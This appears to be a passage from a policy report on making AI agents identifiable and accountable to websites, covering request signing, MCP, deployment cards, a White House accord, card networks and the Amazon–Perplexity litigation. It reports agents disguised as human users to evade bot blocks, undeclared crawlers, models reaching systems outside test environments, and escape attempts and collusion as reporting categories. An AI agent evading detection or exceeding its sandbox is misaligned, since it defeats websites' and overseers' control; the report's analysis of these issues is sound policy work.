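Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety evaluations of particular agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its model, so a reassuring report on the model can mislead a buyer. Over half of the Index's safety fields (135 of 240) were empty. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria, so they can't show whether disclosure is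 improving, but a first round of publicity evidently didn't fix the lack of safety information.

### Who signs requests now

More companies have started signing their agents' requests since the Index closed. Signing lets a website check which service sent a request instead of trusting the name the request gives. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how companies use the main signing protocol as of September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outbound requests. Google signs some requests from its agent and calls this experimental. Amazon signs the browser traffic of agents that run on Bedrock AgentCore, its cloud service for companies that build agents.

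Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so a shop that rejected unsigned requests in Google's name would turn away genuine customers. If Google signed every request, the shop could treat unsigned ones as fakes. Google advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. Partial signing is a reasonable way to test a system, but it does not allow shops to make signatures a condition of access.

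Amazon's AgentCore has a different limit. It signs requests with a key that belongs to the service, so a shop can tell that a request came from Amazon's platform but not which of Amazon's customers sent it. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the shop may have to block all of them or tolerate the misbehavior. Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers, which would solve this. In the meantime, a platform that signs for everyone gets many small developers' requests signed with one decision, including those of some developers who would never have set up signing themselves.

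The Index's count at the end of 2025 is still the best evidence on which companies don't sign. It listed 29 agents without signatures, including Comet and Anthropic's agents, though some may have started signing since.

OpenAI went first, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether Google and Amazon were following its example or responding to the networks and payment companies that were building support for signatures at the same time.

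### An agent that can be recognised can be blocked

A website can use an agent's signature to log, limit, admit or refuse the agent, as Rijo points out. The first developer to sign can't control which of these the website chooses. Suppose a shop Ana buys from doesn't want shopping agents, perhaps because they skip the advertisements or because the shop is about to launch its own. It can block a signed agent with a single rule. A competitor's agent that looks like a person using Chrome gets through, and Ana may conclude that the competitor's product is better.

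Some developers advertise their agents' ability to get past website blocks. According to Staufer and colleagues, Browser Use advertises that its agent bypasses bot-detection systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user acts as a human assistant would, and so need not obey robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a website automated visitors should avoid. Perplexity publishes names for its crawler and its user-driven fetcher, but Cloudflare reported also finding undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic browser names to get around blocks.

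Amazon threatened legal action over similar behaviour by Perplexity's Comet because the agent did not identify itself, and then sued Perplexity in 2025. Few websites can afford to do the same. Most treat an agent that does not identify itself as another customer, so its developer faces no penalty.

In the worked example, suppose services with 10% of traffic refuse every agent that identifies itself, and each refusal hurts a developer as much as good treatment elsewhere helps it. A developer's gain from conforming would fall from y to y − 0.1. To start adoption, services with more than 38% of traffic would have to commit in advance to rewarding conforming agents, up from 28%. Each additional percentage point of traffic handled by blocking services would raise this threshold by one point.

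This risk exists only if unsigned agents can go undetected. If a shop that blocks agents can recognise them without a signature, it will block the unsigned ones too, and a developer loses nothing by signing. Signing may even help, since a shop that is suspicious of bots in general could make an exception for an agent it can identify. Better detection would therefore give a hesitant developer more reason to sign than an appeal to go first would.

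A developer could also sign only at services that have promised to treat signed agents well. This removes most of the risk, but it leaves the agent anonymous at the services that trust it least, which are most likely to need someone to complain to.

Size offers better protection against being blocked. A shop that blocks ChatGPT's agent could lose many orders, and its customers would notice, while blocking a little-known agent would lose it only a few. The largest developers can therefore move first most safely, and their traffic contributes most towards critical mass. But if Katz and Shapiro are right, these developers are also the most likely to resist a common identifier, though OpenAI's early signing is some evidence against that.

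### Why the Model Context Protocol spread faster

Agent developers can agree on a standard quickly when it suits them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to data sources and software tools, in November 2024. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the Index supported it. That figure may overstate use, because developers often promote their own connectors ahead of MCP ones. Still, by September 2026, Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* described MCP as the de facto standard and the layer beneath most agent deployments.

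Before MCP, each AI vendor had its own incompatible way of connecting an agent to a company's systems. With ten agents and 50 data sources, that could mean 500 separate connections. If each agent and each source supports one shared protocol, 60 are enough. MCP spread quickly mainly because those who adopt it benefit right away. The saving in total work explains less, since an accountability standard might also save a great deal of work. A developer that adds MCP can connect its agent to every existing MCP source that same day, and can sell the result. A company that puts its customer database behind MCP can use it with its own agent even if nobody else ever connects.

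MCP also needs no enforcement, because if one side doesn't support the protocol, the connection fails and somebody fixes it. But when an agent has no identifier, Ana's shop still takes the order, and the omission only matters weeks later, mainly to Ana and her bank.

Accountability features have therefore made uneven progress within MCP. The protocol still has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, so a company may be unable to find out afterwards what its agent did and who authorised it. But a July 2026 release lets companies control agents' access centrally, through the identity systems they already use for staff. IT departments can now grant or revoke an agent's access to a particular system much as they would an employee's. Duraphe considers this a real improvement. One would expect this kind of feature to arrive first, because it protects the company that turns it on.

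Adding a log format to MCP may be the easiest way to spread the record-keeping part of a standard, since so many agents already support the protocol. Developers could ignore an optional format as easily as they ignore other logging advice, but if MCP's maintainers made it compulsory, they would risk breaking connections that work today. The logs would also be limited to what passes through MCP, so they would contain no record of an agent typing Ana's password into an ordinary checkout page, as hers did.

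The Index also covers Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Only six of the 30 agents supported it, all of them business platforms. Agent2Agent is newer than MCP, which explains part of the difference in adoption. But supporting it also has no benefit until other agents support it too. In this respect, Agent2Agent is more like an agent identifier than MCP is.

### Would one deployment card lead to others?

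Hadfield and colleagues are more hopeful that developers can lead by example. Developers already publish model cards or system cards, which mostly report tests done before a model's release. The workshop proposed model deployment cards, which would report what happens after release, perhaps every quarter. One half would cover outside use, with figures on misuse, successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, cheating, and incidents reported to the police. The other half would cover the developer's own use of its models, including escape attempts, signs of collusion between agents, and the number of employees with access to the model's weights. Auditors or regulators might see more than the public does.

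The first step in the argument for voluntary adoption is that developers already hold most of the data, so the cards would take little work to produce. The second is that once one developer publishes a card, people will ask the others why they haven't, and the practice could spread through the industry.

Published safety frameworks offer a partial precedent. These documents set out how a developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these documents, yet the number of leading laboratories with one grew from one to three in about eight months, roughly as Hadfield and colleagues predict. Governments were also pressing companies for such commitments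 throughout this period, so this wasn't purely imitation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments frameworks of this kind.

The practice was less common outside the leading laboratories. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues could connect 15 of the 30 agents to a published safety framework, and found no framework documentation for ten. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published framework. System cards were less common, covering seven agents, and only four had a card for the agent itself. General business certifications, such as the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were much more common, and only five agents had none documented. Business customers routinely ask suppliers for those certificates, but few ask for a system card. Social pressure seems to work well on a few rivals that are constantly compared with each other, but poorly on companies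 that nobody is comparing.

Disclosure has also slipped at the laboratories that helped establish it. In an early case, OpenAI did not update the GPT-4 system card for new versions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until some weeks later. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies kept the practice but made exceptions when a release was ready before its documentation was, and nobody could penalise them for it.

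A fixed quarterly date would help with lateness, because everyone would notice a missing card, but it would do less to improve what the cards report. A developer that reports 40 escape attempts looks worse than a competitor that reports none, even if the competitor hardly looked for them, so the most careful developer may publish the most alarming card. Its openness makes it an easier target, just as signing requests does for an agent.

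Flattering figures would therefore probably spread first. Similarly, developers have already published capability test results for nine of the 30 agents, but often no safety evaluations for those same agents. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles and choose which evidence to release. The first developer to issue a deployment card could limit the problem by also publishing its definitions and counting methods. Competitors might still decline to use them, but they would then have to explain why their numbers were not comparable.

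### Six companies and the White House

When a government brings companies together to sign on the same day, no company has to go first. The Biden administration did this in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI in July and eight more joined in September (White House, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

President Trump's administration did something similar on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House's December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI. Public pressure helped bring about the signing. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*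 reports that it came amid growing calls for tighter guardrails, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord has four layers of control but came without dates. In October the administration's AI task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed deadlines:

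| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

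The wording gives the companies some flexibility. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

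Even if all six companies meet every deadline, the accord will govern only how they supervise their models internally. It doesn't require any agent to carry an identifier, keep a record that outsiders can use, or give a victim someone to contact. If Ana's shopping agent came from one of the six, an auditor might examine whether the company can detect a model that enters systems it shouldn't, but Ana's shop would still see a correct password followed by an order for three laptops.

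Some of the work companies do to monitor their own models could also help investigators. A company has to keep records of what its models access to tell whether they have accessed anything they shouldn't, and an investigator could later ask for those records. Companies would still decide how long to keep the records and whether to hand them over.

The accord's members also only partly overlap with the companies that sign requests. OpenAI and Google do both, at least in part. Amazon signs requests but has not joined the accord, and Perplexity has not joined it either. The members do include the suppliers of the three model families on which most agents depend, and the members have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to commit to signing all of their agents' requests from the same day, so that no member would be the only one whose agents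 a shop could recognise and block.

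## What power do websites, networks and payment companies have?

Even if every large developer signed its agents' requests, Ana's shop would be no safer until somebody checked the signatures and treated agents differently because of them. The shop could do this itself, but more often a network would, meaning a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic between many websites and their visitors. The payment company that handles the sale could also insist on knowing which agent is buying. Some of these companies set rules for thousands of shops, so one decision could replace years of persuading shops individually.

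### How a site checks a signature

The signatures that OpenAI, Google and Amazon attach to their agents' requests follow a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), set out how it works:

1. The developer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures.
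2. The developer publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own web domain.
3. When the agent contacts a shop, it adds three lines to the request. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and another gives the address of the directory.
4. The shop, or the network in front of it, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key so that it needn't fetch it again for the next request.

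The main advantage is that the two sides need no earlier contact. An agent could instead share a secret password with each website it visits, but no developer could manage that for millions of sites. Lists of network addresses are unreliable because cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them. Rijo reckons such a list is out of date within a week.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that directory signed the request. If the shop knows that the domain belongs to OpenAI, it can conclude that OpenAI's service sent the request, unless someone has stolen the key. The shop learns very little from an unfamiliar domain, because a fraudster can register a new one, publish a key, sign every request correctly, and move to another domain once the first has a bad reputation. Meunier and Major accept this limit. They designed the protocol for "honest clients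 that want to be recognised across requests", and it does not cover good conduct, authorisation or the identity of the human user. Networks have to judge conduct separately, as Cloudflare has begun to do for the bots it verifies, according to its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026).

The signature may not cover what the agent did. It only has to cover the domain the agent is contacting and the address of the directory, so Ana's agent could sign its order for three laptops without the signature proving that it had ordered three. Someone who captured such a request could reuse the signature on a different order at the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. Developers can also make the signature cover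 the page address and the contents of the request, but most automated requests only fetch pages and have no contents worth signing.

The developer also can't cancel a stolen key immediately. They can delete it from the directory, but sites will keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies, which could take a day.

Web Bot Auth supplies the half of an accountability standard's identifier that names a service. It doesn't supply a lasting record, and Meunier and Major don't define a way for websites to share their assessments of an agent. A shop would still have to find out where to send a complaint.

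### From a blog post to a draft standard

Most of the protocol's history comes from one company:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes the proposal, and files a first draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) later that month |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare starts accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots |
| 28 August 2025 | Cloudflare adds a category for signed agents that act for individual users |
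| 23 October 2025 | The IETF approves the charter of a working group |
| 30 October 2025 | Cloudflare publishes a format for registries of signing agents, developed with Amazon's AgentCore |
| 4 May 2026 | Google publishes guidance on verifying its agent |
| 1 September 2026 | The working group adopts the protocol as a document of its own |

When a working group adopts a text, it is agreeing to work on the text, not approving it. The September version is a draft intended to become a standard, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

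Sites were already using the protocol during the roughly ten months when the working group had no documents of its own. Cloudflare could start early because it controlled signature checking for all its customers, and it says roughly a fifth of websites use its network. In the worked example, services with 28% of traffic had to commit in advance to rewarding conforming agents. Cloudflare is closer than any other single company to being able to make that commitment. But it has promised only to check signatures, and its customers decide what an agent gets for having one.

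Akamai, a network that competes with Cloudflare, also checks signatures before requests reach its customers' sites. Rijo lists Vercel, which hosts websites, and Shopify, which runs online shops, among the companies that have added support. Since these companies serve so many sites, the ability to check signatures is probably no longer the main obstacle.

There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that carries a signature, though partial evidence suggests it is low. Just two companies' agents made most of the agent requests that one security firm observed in a month (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. At the end of that month, few requests carried a signature (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

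In the worked example, a developer with a third of agent traffic could start adoption by itself. If Muse's lead holds across the web, Meta has more than that. The firm that reported the lead sees only the sites it protects and can count only the agents it recognises, but Meta's decision about whether to sign everything may now matter more than any other developer's.

### Easier access, paid access and refusal

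Smoother access is the mildest reward a site can offer. Websites limit how many requests a visitor can send per minute, and they give visitors that look automated puzzles known as challenges or CAPTCHAs. Either can stop an agent from finishing its task, so a developer benefits if the site relaxes them for signed requests. Akamai's customers can choose to allow, challenge, delay or block an agent whose signature is valid. Amazon has promoted signing on AgentCore as a way to reduce the CAPTCHAs agents meet. Few sites publish their settings, so it is hard to tell how many give signed agents higher limits. The reward costs a site almost nothing, but it will lose value as agents get better at solving the puzzles.

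Sites can also charge crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk. On the day Cloudflare began accepting signatures, it opened a private test of "pay per crawl", which lets a site respond to a crawler with a demand for payment instead of the page. A site must identify a crawler to charge it, so paid access gives sites their own reason to use identifiers and is a promising way to spread them.

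But agents can increasingly pay without identifying themselves. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents and extended paid access from crawlers to any caller and any resource, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026). Identification is optional, and a site may not care who sent an agent that pays on the spot. The payment covers the site's costs but doesn't help anyone the agent later harms.

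The strongest power is to refuse agents access, and Cloudflare has made that easy. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) explains that since July 2026 all its customers have been able to manage agents separately from search crawlers and from bots that collect training data. A news site can therefore block agents and still appear in search results. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) describes further tools for monitoring and controlling personal agents in particular. Amazon has blocked Muse from its store.

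None of this yet makes access depend on meeting an accountability standard. A site that blocks Muse, or all agents, shuts out identified agents along with the rest, which gives developers one more reason not to sign.

A site also cannot refuse agents it doesn't detect. The security company DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, 2026). Even if all the other sites stopped nine of the ten, the average site would have stopped about 31% of the visitors. In the worked example, the standard collapsed when services caught fewer than 44% of disguised agents.

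That comparison is rough. The 44% depends on invented costs, and DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its figures also weight small and large sites equally, and some sites may have let the visitors in on purpose. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most websites could not enforce a rule against unidentified agents today. DataDome also found that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, which suggests that more people are doing what Ana did with her password.

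### Why websites might check without being asked

Services may have a stronger motive than the worked example assumed. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that websites bear most of the burden when people use agents. Rijo explains the argument in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). When an agent runs on its operator's computers, the website sees the agent and not the person behind it. If a customer disputes an order or a thief misuses a password, the website has to deal with it using less information than it would have about an ordinary visitor. If an agent reads an article for someone, the publisher pays to serve the page and nobody sees the advertisements.

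A website that distrusts traffic from a VPN, which hides a visitor's network address, can block it and ask the visitor to switch the VPN off. Cloudflare argues that blocking agents would not work once they make up most traffic, because the site would be turning away most of its customers. It proposes the Intermediation Principle, under which users and websites keep the same relationship and responsibilities when an agent comes between them. Sites would need to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user behind an agent. The agent and its operator would also have to be accountable, since an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

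Cloudflare sells the tools it recommends, and its paying customers are websites, so one would expect it to take their side. Its list of 14 problems leaves out much of what sites gain from agents, such as orders from people who would never have browsed the shop themselves. But the basic point about Ana's shop is sound. When a customer disputes an online card payment as unauthorised, the shop often bears the loss. A shop that checks agents may avoid some of those losses even if no other shop checks. That puts it in a much better position than a service asked to sign receipts for somebody else's benefit.

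Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID to make checks more precise. A hash is a code computed from another value, such as an account name, in a way that is very hard to reverse. The same account produces the same code each time, so a site can recognise a returning user without learning the user's name. If one person uses Muse to abuse a shop, the shop can act against that person's code and keep serving Muse's other users.

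Only the agent's operator knows which account is behind a request, so the scheme depends on operators sending the code. Cloudflare has announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to take the work to standards bodies, but as of early November it had not named the members. Until Meta or OpenAI commits to sending codes, shops can't rely on receiving them.

The code also identifies an account rather than a single session, so a shop that blocked Ana's code over one hijacked session would block her harmless sessions too. If every site received the same code for her, sites could track her across the web, which pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent.

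Cloudflare has described a more private approach based on anonymous credentials, which let users prove something, such as that they are within a request limit, without revealing who they are. These would protect honest users, such as someone ordering a pizza, from being blocked because an attacker uses the same platform. They are better suited to limiting traffic than to settling Ana's dispute, because somebody eventually has to find out who gave the order.

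### Card networks at the checkout

Southern reports that most agent requests in the security firm's data went to product and search pages rather than the checkout. A payment company therefore sees only a small part of what agents do, but that part includes the transactions in which people can lose the most money.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which the two companies worked on with Cloudflare in October 2025, build on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. A developer registers its agent with the card network. When the agent visits a participating shop, it signs its requests, and the shop or its network checks the signature against the keys of registered agents. Visa's protocol distinguishes an agent that is browsing from one that is ready to pay, and it can carry details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. Mastercard issues a token that replaces the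 card number and is tied to a particular agent. The bank can then see that an agent is making the purchase and apply the customer's limits.

A shop learns almost nothing from a Web Bot Auth signature if it doesn't know the domain behind it. Registration with Visa helps because the shop then knows that Visa has accepted the agent. Akamai describes a similar aim for Know Your Agent, a protocol from the payments company Skyfire that ties an agent to a verified organisation or user.

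A card network can set rules for many shops because nearly all of them already have a contract that requires them to comply. That contract is usually with a bank that processes card payments, not with the network. The network makes rules for these banks, which write them into their contracts with shops. The card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, spread this way. A shop that refuses such a rule risks losing the ability to take cards, which few shops can do without.

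Networks can also change behaviour without refusing anyone, by deciding who bears a loss. In October 2015 the main US card networks began to charge the cost of certain counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, the shop or the card's issuer, had not adopted chip technology. They could make a similar rule for agents. A shop that accepted an order from an unregistered agent would bear the loss in a dispute, but a shop that had checked a registered agent would not. Each shop would then have a reason to check regardless of what other shops did, so the rule would counter both free-riding and a failure to coordinate.

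Visa and Mastercard launched their schemes as optional for shops, and uptake appears to be at an early stage. Rijo mentions the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands, which Mastercard completed with Rabobank. That payment shows that the system works there, but not how many shops use it.

Ana's case also shows how an agent can avoid the schemes without trying to. Her agent logged in with her password and used the card the shop had on file. To the card network, this would look like any other order from a returning customer, and only the shop could notice that an agent had placed it. A Visa or Mastercard rule would therefore work only if shops could detect agents or if there were a reason for agents to identify themselves, such as a customer wanting an enforceable $600 limit.

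### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon, which has more money and better engineers than almost any other retailer, has spent over a year finding out what a service can do about an agent that doesn't identify itself.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that customers had log in to their Amazon accounts and buy things. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the assistant as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to a summary on Mondaq. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

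Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon accounts and required it to destroy the data those agents had collected.

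On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Comet runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer was using a tool to access Amazon's computers, and the law punishes the person who gains access.

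The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, as McCarthy explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

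The ruling is narrow. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it leaves open claims for breach of contract and other wrongs, and that a company whose servers contact a website directly could still be liable for hacking. Many agents work this way. Muse, for example, controls a browser in the cloud, so its developer runs a greater legal risk than Perplexity did.

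The ruling gives more legal protection to agents that run in the customer's own browser than to cloud agents, so a developer that expects websites to object to its agent has a reason to choose the browser design. This makes accountability harder, because an agent in the customer's browser is much harder to tell from the customer. A cloud agent is relatively easy to identify, since its requests come from its operator's computers and the operator can sign them all.

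Amazon can still set terms for its own customers, as the court noted in a footnote. It could forbid them to use unidentified agents and close the accounts of those who do. But it would be punishing shoppers, whom it wants to keep, for something Perplexity designed. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, adds that if websites rely more on such terms, people could get into legal trouble by failing to check the rules of every site they visit. A small shop would find even enforcing its terms difficult, since it would first have to notice the agent.

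On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, claiming that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling rested on a preliminary record, so new facts could change the outcome. The district court had not decided the case as of late September.

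Constantin also reports that Amazon blocked Muse. Amazon did this about three weeks before Meta started signing Muse's requests, so it must have had another way to recognise the agent. This supports the view that the developer of a well-known cloud agent loses little by signing, at least at the largest shops, because they can block the agent anyway.

For now, a shop that wants to keep out an agent like Comet has to detect it by technical means or persuade its customers not to use it. Anti-hacking law offers little help in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, and courts elsewhere may follow that court's reasoning.

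### Who decides which agents get in?

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the protocol for signed requests the right move for accountable traffic but objects to how Cloudflare uses it. To join Cloudflare's list of signed agents, a developer has to apply, meet its policies and send enough traffic. Cloudflare also removes agents whose traffic goes quiet. A new developer may be unable to get enough traffic to qualify without already being on the list. The article regards these rules as quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else, and both descriptions seem fair.

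Supporters can reply that the protocol is open. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking Cloudflare, and any site can check the signature itself or use a different network. The registry format that Cloudflare published in October 2025 would let other organisations keep their own lists. For instance, a shop could trust a consumer group's list instead of Cloudflare's.

This reply is right about what the technology allows, but it underestimates how much convenience matters. Most small shops will never choose a list. They will keep the default setting in their network or shop software, so whoever sets that default will in practice decide which agents can buy from them. Competing lists would help much more if networks let their customers switch between lists as easily as they can now block agents.

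The companies with this power also have commercial interests. Cloudflare sells protection from bots, charges agents for access and helped to write the protocol. Amazon runs a service that signs other companies' agents but keeps Muse out of its own store. Card networks have cut off unpopular customers before. In December 2010 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US government documents, without a court order. A network that could block an agent at every checkout would face similar pressure.

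Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. An accountability standard could require these of gatekeepers, just as it requires identifiers from agents. But gatekeepers have little reason to adopt such requirements voluntarily, and the small developers who would benefit most have no power to insist on them.

Users may also drift towards a few certified deployers. If shops admit ChatGPT's agent and challenge an unfamiliar one, Ana will sensibly pick ChatGPT's, even if the other is cheaper or protects her privacy better. A small developer can partly avoid this by relying on the reputation of a platform that signs for all its customers, as AgentCore does, but it then depends on how the platform's other customers behave.

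People who run agents on their own computers have the least to offer a gatekeeper, because they have no company behind them and too little traffic to qualify for a list. Chan, Ezell and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggest free open-source tools that would let these people give their agents identifiers. Web Bot Auth makes such tools fairly easy to build. A program could create the keys, publish the directory and sign the requests, and the user would need only a web address for the directory.

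If honest users can create an identifier in a minute with free tools, so can fraudsters, who can also replace one that gets a bad reputation. Shops will therefore be wary of all new identifiers. The fairest response is probably to start each one with modest permissions, enough to browse and make small purchases, and to extend these as the agent builds a good history. Web Bot Auth suits this approach because an agent keeps the same identifier when its owner replaces the keys. An owner who wanted to spend $2,700 on the first day could offer other evidence, such as a card network's token or a registry entry tied to a legal name.

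A shop would have to keep a visitor's history itself or share it with others, and the protocol provides no way to share it. Someone who visits a hundred shops once each would be unknown to every one of them. A registry that collected histories could vouch for that person, but it would become another gatekeeper.

Self-run agents are currently more likely to go undetected than to be blocked. They send requests from an ordinary home connection, often through an ordinary browser, and most websites can't tell them from their owners. While that lasts, owners have little to gain from declaring their agents. Agents will be more likely to be blocked as detection improves, so the free tools should be built, and rules agreed for what an unknown but identified agent can do, before shops start refusing agents without identifiers.

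## Which early adopters tipped earlier internet standards?

Websites, email services and network operators have faced the same wait for adoption that now holds up agent identifiers. Four of their security standards began with few users, and no general law made companies adopt them. Two are now close to universal, one spread quickly after two companies insisted on it, and one is still partly in use after more than a decade.

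### Six ways to start

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes six ways to attract the first adopters of a security standard. The last column of the table below applies each to AI agents.

| Approach | Earlier example | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for everyone | None, because no government can bind the whole internet | Would need a law |
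| Mandate for some | Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use encryption | A government buys only conforming agents |
| Bundling with something useful | The designers of a new internet protocol, IPv6, built an encryption standard into it | A payment token that comes with an identifier |
| Adoption inside one organisation | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices | A company gives identifiers to its internal agents |
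| Coordination | A consortium helped financial firms plan new technology together | Developers all start signing on the same day |
| Subsidy | The US government paid for free software to support DNSSEC, which secures the internet's directory of names | Free tools for creating identifiers |

Some of these methods affect only the companies they target. By 2006 the card companies' rule had brought encryption to shops and banks, but there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million .com names. A card-network rule for agents might likewise make checkouts safer but change little elsewhere.

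Ozment and Schechter expected DNSSEC to become widespread through subsidies, bundling and a mandate for US government agencies. Twenty years later, few .com names use it. An unsigned name works in every browser, so most owners have no reason to sign theirs.

Standards that prove who sent a message raise the extra problem of how to treat unsigned messages. Suppose Bob gets an unsigned email with Alice's name on it. It is a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may be real if she doesn't. If Bob accepts unsigned email, signatures are almost useless, but if he rejects it, he loses touch with everyone who hasn't adopted them. An online shop faces the same choice with unsigned AI agents. Ozment and Schechter proposed letting senders announce, in a place that attackers can't alter, that they sign everything.

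### Ten networks that could have secured internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. The protocol they use does not check these announcements, so a network can announce somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for them.

In 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, simulated the spread of path validation, a remedy in which networks can check every step of a route. It works only if every network on the route takes part, so early adopters get almost no security from it. Gill and colleagues looked for a different incentive and found one in the money that internet service providers (ISPs) earn by carrying traffic. Their simulation covered about 36,000 networks and made these assumptions:

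- ISPs care about how much customer traffic they carry, and not about security.
- An ISP adopts if it expects its traffic to exceed (1 + θ) times the current level, where θ stands for the cost of adopting. It looks only one round ahead.
- Networks that have adopted prefer fully secure routes, but only to break ties between equally good ones.
- An ISP that adopts also sets up a simple version for its "stub" customers. These are networks, such as a university's, that carry nobody else's traffic, and they make up 85% of the total.

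In the main run, θ was 5% and ten companies adopted at the start. Five were large content providers (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight) and five were big carriers (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent). They triggered adoption by 85% of all networks, including 80% of ISPs.

Competition drove much of the adoption. For example, Sprint could reach one small network through either of two ISPs with equally good routes. One ISP adopted and took the traffic, and the other adopted three rounds later to win it back. These gains were temporary because competitors caught up, but ISPs that never adopted ended up with 13% less traffic on average.

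When deployment costs were low, almost any group of early adopters could spread the standard. Once the cost threshold θ reached 10%, 200 random networks had much less influence than the five best-connected ISPs. At 50%, even the 200 best-connected ISPs got only 53% of networks to adopt, and nearly all of those were stubs whose ISPs had set up the standard for them.

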